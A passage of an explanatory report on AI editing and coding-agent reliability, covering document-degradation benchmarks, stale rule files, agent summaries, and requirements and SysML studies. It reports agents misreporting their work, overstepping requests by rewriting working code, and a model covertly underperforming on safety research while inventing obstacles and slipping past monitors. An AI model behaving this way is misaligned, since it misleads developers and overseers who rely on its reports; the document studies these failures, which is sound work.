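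GPT-5.2 did better on documents with repeated structures, many numbers, or a lot of punctuation or symbols, and worse on ordinary prose. The effects were small, and the two largest, for repetition and prose, were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. A pump's parts list may therefore survive editing better than the paragraphs explaining why the engineer chose each part. A design document contains both, so it may degrade more than the science and engineering average.

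Splitting and merging files or sorting entries into categories damaged documents more than local changes to text did. Scores averaged 94.0% for edits that needed one type of operation and 82.6% for edits that needed five.

### A few large errors cause most of the damage

Average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents often stay almost intact for several rounds and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one. Laban and colleagues call any drop of at least 10 points a critical failure. These failures accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total losses and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini had no critical failures in 62% of its runs.

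Several clean edits are therefore weak evidence that the next one will be clean, and an engineer who checks only the final document may have to trace an error back through many versions. A critical failure can involve little text, since one wrong quantity can lower the score sharply.

The researchers also estimated how much of the damage came from missing content and how much from incorrect content. They counted items, such as ingredients or payments, before and after a round trip:

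- coverage = items after ÷ items before, up to a maximum of 1
- deletion = 1 − coverage
- corruption = coverage − score

If an accounting ledger has 100 payments and the model returns 95 with a score of 0.75, the loss of 0.25 is split into 0.05 for deletion and 0.20 for corruption. The method isn't exact. If a model drops one payment and invents another, the count stays the same, so the whole loss is counted as corruption.

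Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the Claude models' errors were in content that remained in the document, where they are harder to find. Counting the rows of a parts list would reveal a missing motor, but not a motor whose mass has changed from 4.1 kg to 1.4 kg.

### Longer documents, irrelevant files and varied edits

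Longer documents degraded more, and the difference grew with each edit. Laban and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on shorter and longer versions of documents from five domains, without distractor files. After two interactions, it scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on those of 10,000. After 20, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9.

The harm from distractor files also grew with the number of interactions. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20. Given both results, it may help to give the model only the section that needs changing and leave out unrelated files, although the researchers didn't test splitting a long document this way.

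In an extended test of 100 interactions, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7. The losses slowed but didn't stop. They may have slowed partly because the edits repeated, since most environments had fewer than ten different edits.

The variety of edits mattered more than their number. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 when it repeated the same edit and its reversal ten times, but 66.9 when it rotated through different edits to the same documents. The other three models tested this way showed gaps of 18 to 23 points. An engineer who has a model reorganise a document by supplier, then by subsystem, then by cost may therefore do more harm than one who has it make the same kind of change many times.

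### Why didn't tools help?

In the main test, models had to write out the whole edited document. Laban and colleagues also tested whether tools would help, since a program can move 100 payments into new files without retyping any of them. They gave four models a simple harness, the software that supplies a model with tools. The models could read, write and delete files and run Python programs.

All four models did worse with the tools, losing an average of 6 points. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT-4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. Scores fell even though the models could leave the distractor files unopened, and mostly did. Using tools made the models read two to five times as much text. The test also excluded edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

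In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the user simonw objected that reading a file and writing it back is just another way of passing the whole text through the model. The objection is partly valid, because the harness had no tool for replacing one passage while leaving the rest of the file alone, and GPT-5.4 wrote out files itself, without running code, in 49% of the edits. But the models could have made precise changes with Python, and GPT-5.4 relied on code alone in 45% of the edits.

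Laban told VentureBeat that models rewrite whole files because they can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many file types. Laban recommends giving them narrow tools for each format, such as a function that moves an entry in an accounting file.

*When Do Agents Help?* (2026) asked models to match passages of classical texts with their English translations. In 445 of 452 sessions, the agent used code to cut the English passages out of the supplied text instead of retyping them. The agents scored only 0.5 points higher than a model without tools on the main measure, and 1.2 points higher on a stricter one. The task didn't involve repeated editing, so copying with code could help more where errors accumulate.

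### A stress test, not a forecast

The paper attracted enough attention that its three researchers published a clarification, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026). The clarification describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with limited human checking between steps. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python, and says the test's simple harness doesn't represent products built for a particular kind of work. It also says current commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and better coordination between steps, but gives no measurements of the reduction.

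The clarification fairly describes what the test covers. Few engineers would accept 20 large edits without looking at the document, and fewer would ask a model to reverse every second edit. But the test is also easier than real work in some ways, because the documents are short and each instruction is complete, whereas people often leave out details and add them later.

The score also measures only how well content survives, not whether the model made the requested edit properly. A model that made only half of an edit would have less to reverse and might score higher. To check how often this happened, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps, chosen to cover both high and low scores. The models at least partly attempted the instruction in 93.8% of these steps, but in 16.7% they attempted only part of it. The published scores may therefore be slightly too high.

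Ambiguous instructions could instead exaggerate the degradation, if a model makes a reasonable edit that the second instruction doesn't quite reverse. The researchers reviewed every edit on which both trial models scored below 80% and rewrote or deleted the faulty ones, but less obvious ambiguities could remain. The near-perfect Python scores show that the method doesn't inevitably cause a loss, though they don't rule out unclear instructions in other domains.

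A newer benchmark, OfficeEditBench, tests edits without needing to reverse them. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) explains that a model passes only if it makes every required update to an Office file and preserves the content it was supposed to leave alone. These criteria are closer to what an engineer wants when changing one pump component.

### Newer models and added checks

No one appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These models would probably score higher than those in the paper. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 71.5 with the March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and Laban told VentureBeat that models could soon reach the top of the scale if this continued. But 35 of those 57 points came in the first five months, between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the other 22 took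 11 months.

Other recent tests suggest the problem persists. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents in their original file formats, reports that performance fell substantially across the tested combinations of model and harness when tasks had more dependent steps or required the agent to preserve the document's structure.

Adding a verification step can raise or lower a model's success rate. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested a separate system, Jev, that checked agents' work on spreadsheet tasks and sent back anything it rejected. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate rose from 60.0% to 66.4%, but the rates of the other five models fell, including that of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, which dropped from 87.9% to 81.1%. In one task, GPT-6.1 Sol correctly left some cells blank, then filled them with the word "Keep" after Jev rejected them. A verification loop can therefore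 damage a correct document if the checker is wrong, so Microsoft's claim needs testing for each system.

Ordinary software checks are more predictable. In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, Danjou argues that programmers already have the remedy in linters, which look for suspicious code, and in automatic tests that run after every change. Danjou accepts that a linter would miss a change of meaning, such as a dose changing from 5 mg to 50 mg, because both values are valid numbers. Similarly, 1.4 kg is a plausible mass for a motor.

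A program can catch such a change by comparing the document before and after each edit, provided it knows which parts the model was allowed to touch. *RevGuard* (2026) proposes a system of this kind, in which an agent prepares its edit under a contract and can't quietly widen the contract while it works. In one of its examples, an agent changes a paper's title while a colleague revises another section. The agent then saves the old copy of the whole file with the new title, which erases the colleague's work. The title is correct and the file compiles, so neither checking the title against the instruction nor compiling the file would reveal the loss.

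## Do coding agents follow project rules and report accurately what they did?

Coding agents often break a project's rules and don't reliably report it. Their near-perfect Python scores in DELEGATE-52 show that they can edit code accurately, but that test didn't cover following a team's conventions or describing their own work. When real developers objected to an agent's work, the most common reason was that it had broken an explicit constraint, and more than a fifth of the objections involved an inaccurate report. In a simulated software company, the best agents of late 2026 passed most of the tests but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

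### When a rule file is out of date

A project rule file contains instructions that a coding agent reads at the start of every session. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to record how to build the project and which conventions new code should follow.

A rule file goes out of date when the code changes and nobody updates the file. Suppose a team converts a pump-sizing program from grams to kilograms, but its rule file still says masses are in grams. An agent that follows the file might add a function that returns 12,000 for a 12 kg pump, which the rest of the program would treat as 12,000 kg.

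Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects with conflicts of this kind. For example, the instruction file might ask for messages to be printed to the screen when all the existing code wrote them to a log. The agent had to add a feature, which required four or five choices between the file's convention and the code's. Each of the 16 kinds of conflict appeared in both directions, so a general preference for logging, say, couldn't explain the results.

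Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI used GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project twice without changes and twice with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file. The extra sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code wherever it conflicted with the documentation, and to list the conflicts in the final reply.

| Result (2026 test, 80 runs per column) | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
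| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

For the two agents together, the sentence raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Without it, Claude Code nearly always reported the conflict, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the outdated file. One reply described the existing modules as violating CLAUDE.md, even though the code worked and the file was outdated. A developer who reads such a reply can at least correct the file. Codex CLI rarely warned of the conflict. In the 20 runs where it rewrote existing code to match the file, it removed a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

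An agent receives both the rule file and the code as input, so when they conflict, it can't match both. Following the written rule and pointing out the conflict is defensible, but rewriting working modules is much harder to defend, because the developer had asked only for a new feature.

Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to how the model receives the two sources. The agent's software presents the rule file as an instruction and the code as the output of a file-reading tool. AI companies train models to rank instructions above tool output, so that hostile text hidden in a file or web page can't take control of an agent. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because an agent that obeys instructions would probably change its behaviour when told which source to follow, whatever caused its original choice.

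The file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, and the sentence could cause the opposite error where the code is outdated instead. If a team has just switched to kilograms and updated the rule file but not the code, an agent that follows the sentence would keep using grams. The team therefore needs to decide which source takes precedence in its project. It also needs to maintain the file, which many teams don't do. Xu and Wu cite a finding that, across 441 company code repositories, teams had never changed 73.8% of their AI configuration files after adding them.

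### Saying the code is finished, then editing it

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents stop when little is left to improve. They chose refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, because it has no natural end. They gave Codex and Claude Code 50 short algorithms and 10 highly graded student projects, all in Java. A simulated developer asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why. With five models, this produced 3,000 turns.

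Measures of code quality improved mainly in the first turn and then levelled off, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 turns. On the algorithms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed about eight times as many lines as the original program contained before its first turn without an edit. GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many lines as the original contained and never stopped editing. For each algorithm, it also added and later deleted an average of 13 program elements, such as methods.

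Some agents said that no further change was needed and edited the code in the same turn. Jiang and colleagues measured this as

mismatch rate = turns with both a stop statement and an edit ÷ all turns with a stop statement.

On the student projects, Claude Opus 4.8 had a mismatch rate of 71.7%, more than twice that of any other model. On the algorithms, the rate was 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.3% for Opus 4.8, 16.0% for GPT-5.4, and 4.0% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini.

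An agent that says "no changes needed" but edits the code contradicts itself, though less strictly than a design with two supply voltages does. The agent could consistently think that the code needs no changes and still make one because the user asked. Either way, a developer who reads "no changes needed" may not look for an edit.

The 71.7% is probably too high. The researchers found stop statements by searching for key phrases, then tested the search by checking whether the flagged turns had no edits. About 28% did contain edits. The researchers counted these as false alarms, but the mismatch rate counts the same turns as contradictions. Some may be real contradictions, while in others the agent may have said only that one part of the program needed no changes. The Opus figure also comes from only ten projects, with at most 100 turns in total.

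Agents often resumed making changes after they had stopped. Opus 4.8 was the first to stop on the algorithms, after about three turns on average, but as the requests continued it then changed 6.7 times the original number of lines, compared with 0.4 times for GPT-5.5. This comparison is unfair to Opus, because a model that stops at turn 3 has seven more turns in which to resume, while one that first stops at turn 10 has none. Still, the results show that a model may correctly refuse a request and then comply when it is repeated.

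The agent was also making edits the user had asked for, and by the later turns its context was full of earlier edits that it might imitate. Jiang and colleagues describe their simulated developer as a worst case, and they didn't check whether the code still worked. A developer can avoid much of the problem by asking for a specific improvement, or by not asking again once the quality measures stop improving.

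### What the closing summary leaves out

When an agent finishes a job, it usually writes a short summary, which may be all the developer reads. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these summaries with logs of what the agents had done. They used 5,851 sessions in which real developers worked on their own projects. The software records each action in the log, such as opening a file or running a command, so the agent can't leave anything out. The main measure was

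omission = 1 − (logged actions that the summary refers to ÷ all logged actions).

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a summary and a log, the summaries omitted an average of 90.6% of the actions.

This is less serious than it sounds, partly because the summaries are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median summary made four claims. Because the method matches each claim to at most one action, four claims can cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. Developers also don't need to hear about every file the agent opened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that a complete summary would be as long as the log, and that their results don't show that the summaries are inaccurate about outcomes.

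The researchers tried to measure accuracy by having a model judge whether the log supported each claim, but the judge proved unreliable. On a sample of 99 claims, it accepted 66, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's judgments.

In one summary, a coding agent said that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files for text and never run them. The tests might pass if someone ran them, but the agent had no evidence for its claim. In another summary, an agent reported a new pull request, which is a proposed change for other developers to review, but the log contained no command to create one.

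A summary can also describe the plan instead of the work. The researchers reduced each agent's plan, log and summary to sequences of action types, such as read, write and run, and calculated

repair = share of the summary that matches the plan in order − share that matches the log in order.

A positive score means the summary resembles the plan more than the work. Scores tended to rise as the work departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). But the measure partly guarantees this pattern, because a score can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. If the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the summary that matches the plan also matches the log.

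A summary that leaves things out is also weak evidence that something went wrong. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. It is more useful to check the most important claims against the log, for example by confirming that the agent ran the tests after its last edit.

### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, give better evidence that some reports are wrong, because they studied cases where a developer objected. They analysed 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. Over a quarter of these came from the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. GPT-5.4 identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or pushed back against an agent. Two people reviewed 200 of these episodes and judged 93% genuine.

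The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.3% of the episodes. In one, a developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow. The agent misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes, for example by saying that a feature worked when the developer could see that it didn't. An episode could belong to both groups.

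These are shares of objections, so they don't show how often agents fail. Objections per user message fell during the study, while constraint violations and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of them. Both problems could still have become less common, if faulty code declined faster.

Only 9.3% of episodes showed a resolution in the conversation. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The last figure must understate self-correction, because developers don't object to mistakes that the agent fixes before they notice. Some of the other 90.7% of episodes may also have been resolved, since developers often move on without confirming that a fix worked.

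Some corrections repeat the original request. *SWE-chat* (2026), the paper that introduced the collection of sessions, gives an example in which a user asked an agent to update a project's README file. The agent started running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and resent the request word for word.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on users' own accounts of failures. Agents violated instructions in 13.0% of these reports and departed from an agreed or expected course in 11.5%.

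### Corrections that don't last

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents apply a developer's past corrections to later tasks. It used 19 coding tasks based on real corrections, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. The researchers left these preferences out of the task prompts, supplied the past corrections in several other ways, and made 29 checks of whether the agents followed them. The table gives the average for six models.

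| How the agent received past corrections | Checks passed |
| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 31.6% |
| Through a memory tool that retrieves relevant past corrections | 42.5% |
| As plain-language rules, only those relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| As plain-language rules, the full list | 55.0% |
| As relevant rules, with explicit checks during the work | 70.1% |

Agents with the memory tool still failed 57.5% of the checks. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, like the models in Kruthof's test that could restate the constraints their proposals broke. Removing irrelevant rules didn't help, but checking the work against the relevant ones raised compliance by 16 percentage points. The failure rates are probably higher than usual, because the tasks came from corrections that agents had already ignored at least once.

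Zhou, Guo and colleagues then built TellOnce, a system that turns new corrections into rules and, where possible, into checks. In tests with simulated users on the ClawArena benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated every applicable preference when it had no memory of past corrections. The best competing memory system lowered the violation rate to 81.5%, and TellOnce lowered it to 39.2%. The model's score on the tasks themselves barely changed.

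Agents can also fail to fully apply a correction they have just received. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested agents on requirements that arrived in stages. When a request introduced new information, agents implemented the new behaviour at the first attempt 77.3% of the time. But when a stage failed its checks and the agent received feedback, the result was fully correct within two revisions only 15.4% of the time. After 20.9% of successful repairs, another requirement was still unmet. Of the requirements that had previously worked, 11.4% failed a later check. A developer who tests only the corrected feature would miss these failures.

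More obedience wouldn't always help, because users make mistakes too. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests what happens when a user's edit conflicts with the task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved some tasks without such an edit but failed them with one. It kept the conflicting code in 17.2% of these failed runs and replaced it with other incorrect code in 37.9%.

### Passing tests and finishing the job

SWE-CoWork, a benchmark from a team led by Xinping Lei, combines many of these difficulties. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes its 101 assignments in a simulated software company. In each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues hold different parts of the requirements, some of which conflict. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best of 11 models, passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but fully completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

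One failed test makes an assignment incomplete, just as one missed instruction fails a whole request, which helps explain the gap between the two figures. If each assignment had six independent tests and an agent had a 63% chance of passing each one, the agent would complete about 6% of its assignments.

Missing information was only part of the problem. Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleagues but obtained only 64% of the requirements those colleagues held. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start, their test scores rose by about 16 percentage points, but the models completed no more assignments than before.

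The agents' reports were also often wrong. Of the requirements they reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. This is stronger evidence of inaccurate reporting than a thin summary would be, because it compares specific claims with test results. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building other agents, also found that the coding agents claimed to have completed work when their own records showed they had not.

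Results from a simulated company may not carry over to a real one. *CoworkerBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for office work, warns that simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or patient than people. If so, collecting requirements from real colleagues could be harder.

The gap is similar on a narrower kind of work, payment software. Faisal reports that coding agents averaged 78.1% on Stripe Evals, a benchmark from the company Stripe, but passed every required check in only 29.4% of runs.

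FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The criteria cover correctness, test quality, style, and whether the change stays within its scope. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an independent description of a later version, adds that the grading includes adherence to project conventions. The benchmark therefore penalises some changes that work but break the project's rules.

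Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter criteria. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and reported a score of 49.1%, the highest among the models it compared.

The 49.1% is an average of weighted scores, in which a change gets zero if it fails a criterion that would block it from being merged into the project. It is therefore not the share of changes that maintainers would accept. For example, a model that met the blocking criteria in 60% of tasks and averaged 82% on those would score about 49%. Even so, the score shows that the best public models fall well short of the maintainers' standards on difficult work.

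### Worse work without an explanation

An agent may also do less than it could. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as research into making models more capable. Staff had also seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

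Lack of ability can't easily explain the gap, because the tasks were matched. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The researchers would then also have known that the work wasn't done. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

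Designing a pump is unlikely to raise such doubts, so the result is weak evidence of how often agents underperform in ordinary engineering. It does show that an agent's poor work isn't always an honest attempt. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, so an engineer who reads the agent's explanation may miss it too.

### A large rewrite that succeeded

Agents can still complete very large jobs under supervision. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes how Claude, supervised by one engineer, converted about 535,000 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days.

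Converting an existing program is well suited to automatic checks that don't rely on the agent's own account of its work. The old version defines what the new one must do, so developers can run both on the same input and compare the results. Tests written in JavaScript or TypeScript can run on either version of Bun without changes. Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of memory error.

The Bun rewrite shows that the low completion rates in SWE-CoWork aren't a general limit on what agents can do. But one successful project doesn't give a success rate, and people are less likely to publish an account of a failed rewrite. Bun's developers also didn't have to collect conflicting requirements from 26 colleagues, and they had a working program to compare with the new one. An engineer designing a new pump has such a reference only if a simulation or an earlier pump can provide one.

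## How do these failures appear in requirements and system models?

When language models write requirements, they invent figures and add unrequested details, and two of their answers about the same system can be incompatible. When they review requirements written by people, they miss many of the problems that experts find. Errors in the formal language of a system model are easier to deal with, because a program can find them and the language model can usually correct them in a few attempts. The evidence comes from a handful of small studies, which show the kinds of failure more reliably than their frequency.

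### Requirements, needs and system models

A requirement states something a system must do or a limit it must meet, such as "The pump shall weigh at most 12 kg." Before writing requirements, systems engineers usually describe what the users need, for example a pump that two technicians can lift into place. At that stage, they try not to set figures or choose a design.

A system model is a structured description of a system's parts, their connections and their behaviour. SysML v2 is a standard language for writing such models as text, which engineering tools can also display as diagrams. Because the language has formal rules, a program can detect errors such as a reference to a part that doesn't exist.

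### Comparing a model's documents with experts' work

Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Trust at Your Own Peril*, tested how well general-purpose models write systems engineering documents. They compared the models' writing with expert-written documents about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University created for teaching. They divided the expert documents into 52 passages of one or two paragraphs and wrote a prompt asking for each one. They gave every prompt separately to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude, each time with a description of the vehicle and its missions.

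The researchers first compared the texts with MAUVE, an algorithm that scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. With the first version of the prompts, all three models scored 0. Asking for more specific content barely raised the scores. When the prompts also set the length of each answer, the scores rose to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.99 for Claude. A length limit doesn't improve a model's engineering judgement, so the high scores show only that the texts looked alike.

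Two people then compared Claude's highest-scoring answers with the experts' passages, and a third combined their findings. They identified three kinds of failure.

The first is premature requirements definition, turning a need into a detailed requirement too early. Under "Environmental", the experts wrote that the vehicle must comply with environmental laws and treaties, while Claude wrote that it must work between −20 and +60 °C and withstand sandstorms, without giving a basis for either temperature. The prompt was vague, so it was reasonable to read "environmental" as referring to the weather, but unsupported limits can rule out good designs before anyone has compared them. More than half of the answers to 35 questions of this type contained unjustified "shall" statements. The experts sometimes used "shall" too, so the word itself isn't the problem.

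The second failure is unsubstantiated estimates. Claude set the maximum cost of one vehicle at $383 million, while the experts set it at $0.6 million. For the total cost of owning the fleet, Claude gave $25 million and the experts gave $3.5 billion. By Claude's figures, one vehicle would cost about 15 times as much as buying and maintaining the whole fleet.

The third is a tendency to overspecify. To measure how well the vehicle protects troops, the experts required it to detect mines with a probability above 95%. Claude required it to protect soldiers, civilians and infrastructure from dangers that included terrorism, natural disasters and disease. No test could show that a vehicle meets such a requirement.

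### Which of these are deviations or contradictions?

The three kinds of failure don't correspond neatly to deviation from the input and self-contradiction, so it is easier to sort individual examples.

| Example from Claude's answers | Type of error | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A requirement for joint operations omits the AC-130 gunship | Deviation from the input | The prompt described how the vehicle works with the gunship |
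| Protection from disease | Deviation from the input | The prompt asked for an answer based on the supplied information, which mentioned no such task |
| Temperature limits in a document about needs | Arguably deviation from the input | The prompt named the type of document but didn't explain what belongs in it |
| $383 million for one vehicle | Neither | The input gave no cost, but real vehicle prices show that the figure is absurd |
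| $383 million for one vehicle and $25 million for the fleet | Self-contradiction | Both figures can't be true |

The cost prompts required a specific figure based on the information provided, which contained no costs. Topcu and colleagues would have preferred Claude to say that it couldn't make the estimate, or at least to warn that the figure might be wrong.

Each prompt ran separately, so Claude wrote its second cost figure without seeing the first. The contradiction therefore resembles those that Mündler and colleagues produced by having a model write the same sentence twice. But a document that an engineer built from separate answers would contain both figures.

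The study covers one fictional vehicle and language models that are now several generations old. The people who compared the texts also knew which ones Claude had written. Topcu and colleagues expect all three kinds of failure to persist in newer models, but they didn't test any.

### Misses and false alarms in reviews

Newer models still struggle to review requirements. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station. Three evaluators had already agreed on which of seven quality criteria, if any, each requirement failed. The criteria come from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) and include whether a requirement is necessary, unambiguous and correct. The paper's percentages imply that the evaluators found 30 problems.

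Each model reviewed the requirements 100 times. A miss is a problem the evaluators found but the model didn't, and a false alarm is a problem the model reported but the evaluators didn't find. The table gives the median results for five of the models. The last column shows results for a second set of 20 requirements, which students with no training in systems engineering wrote in 20 minutes.

| Model (2026 test) | Problems found, NASA set | False alarm rate, NASA set | Problems found, student set |
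| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 24% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% | 25% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 20% | 40% |

The paper's summary gives the 47% figure to the best Anthropic model, but the detailed results give it to GPT-5.

The false alarm rate is the share of sound judgements that the model wrongly marked as problems. The NASA set had 87 sound judgements, so even a rate of 11% produces many false alarms. In a typical review, Claude Opus 4.7 found about ten of the 30 problems and raised about ten false alarms, so roughly half of its warnings were wrong.

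A false alarm wastes time immediately. Suppose a model flags "The pump shall weigh at most 12 kg" as ambiguous. An engineer has to read the warning and reject it, or may waste more time rewriting a sound requirement. The lost time is usually limited, because the engineer can see what the model flagged.

A missed error causes no trouble at first. If someone writes 40 litres an hour instead of 40 litres a minute, the sentence is clear and a supplier can build a pump to match it, so the mistake may stay hidden until the laser overheats in a test. Shefa and colleagues cite earlier estimates that correcting a requirement costs about 8 times as much during design as at the requirements stage, 20 times as much during manufacturing, and 100 times as much during integration and testing. A project can therefore tolerate quite a few false alarms to avoid missing one serious error, provided that engineers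 keep reading the warnings.

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the criteria that depend on the purpose of the system. A requirement is correct if it accurately reflects the need behind it, and in a typical run the model missed 89% of the problems with correctness. It missed about half of the ambiguities, which a reader can often spot from the sentence alone. It also missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, but the reported rates imply that the set contained only one, so this result doesn't show that the model is generally unable to recognise them.

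Using a newer model or a lower temperature did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 found fewer problems than GPT-5 on both sets, and GPT-5.4's median stayed between 32% and 40% at five temperatures from 0 to 1. The prompts included no worked examples, so better instructions might improve the results. The evaluators' agreed list is also a demanding standard, because one expert working alone might miss some of the same problems.

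### Can several runs make up for one another?

Individual reviews by Claude Opus 4.7 found between 13% and 50% of the problems in the NASA set. When runs vary this much, combining them may reveal more than a single run. Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026) tested this on security requirements in *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*. They used 24 runs from 12 combinations of model and prompting method to turn ten general controls from ISO/IEC 27002, an international security standard, into requirements for a specific system.

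Experts judged 72 of the resulting requirements to be valid. On average, a single combination found fewer than half of them. Pooling all 24 runs recovered all 72 but also brought in 111 invalid requirements, about 61% of the pooled list. The count of 72 appears to include only requirements that the runs generated. If so, the pool was bound to contain all of them, and the system may need others that no run proposed.

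To make the list easier to review, the researchers ranked the requirements by how many runs had proposed each one. They then gave more weight to runs from more reliable models. With this weighting, a randomly chosen valid requirement ranked above a randomly chosen invalid one about 87% of the time. Reviewers could start with the most promising requirements, but they would still have to read far down the list to find the valid ones that few runs had proposed.

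Voting works here because many of the invalid requirements came from only one model or run. If most runs made the same error, voting would move it to the top of the list. The study used older models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1, and covered only ten controls.

### Correcting a system model until a checker accepts it

The errors in the previous studies needed expert judgement to identify. A program can identify many errors in SysML v2. LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues (2026), in *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement*, used this to correct system models automatically:

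1. A language model receives a description in ordinary English and writes a complete system model.
2. SysIDE, a checker from a production modelling tool, lists the errors.
3. A program puts the description, the current draft and the list of errors into a new prompt.
4. The language model writes a new draft, and the process repeats until SysIDE finds no errors.

SysIDE checks more than grammar. In one example, a system model defines a tyre with a width, then uses the tyre's height in a formula. The grammar is correct, but SysIDE rejects the model because nothing called "height" exists. Of the 369 first drafts that had valid grammar, 60 failed SysIDE's check.

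The researchers tested four language models on 151 descriptions, for a total of 604 cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed on its first attempt in 83% of cases, while GPT-5.2 Codex, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.2 and Mistral Large passed in 39% to 42%. The table gives the combined results.

| Correction rounds | Cases accepted so far |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 51.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% |
| 2 | 94.4% |
| 3 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
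| 7 | 100% |

How quickly drafts pass is more informative than the final 100% pass rate, because the process stops only when the checker accepts a draft. Each of the first three rounds fixed about two thirds of the cases still failing. The length of the system model had almost no relation to the number of rounds it needed.

The language models didn't always fix the errors that the checker reported. Of 1,502 distinct errors that SysIDE reported and then checked for in the next draft, 240 were still there. In 155 of these cases, the language model hadn't changed the line SysIDE flagged. This is deviation from the input, since the error message was in the prompt, but a later round eventually corrected the errors.

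### A valid model of a pump that is too heavy

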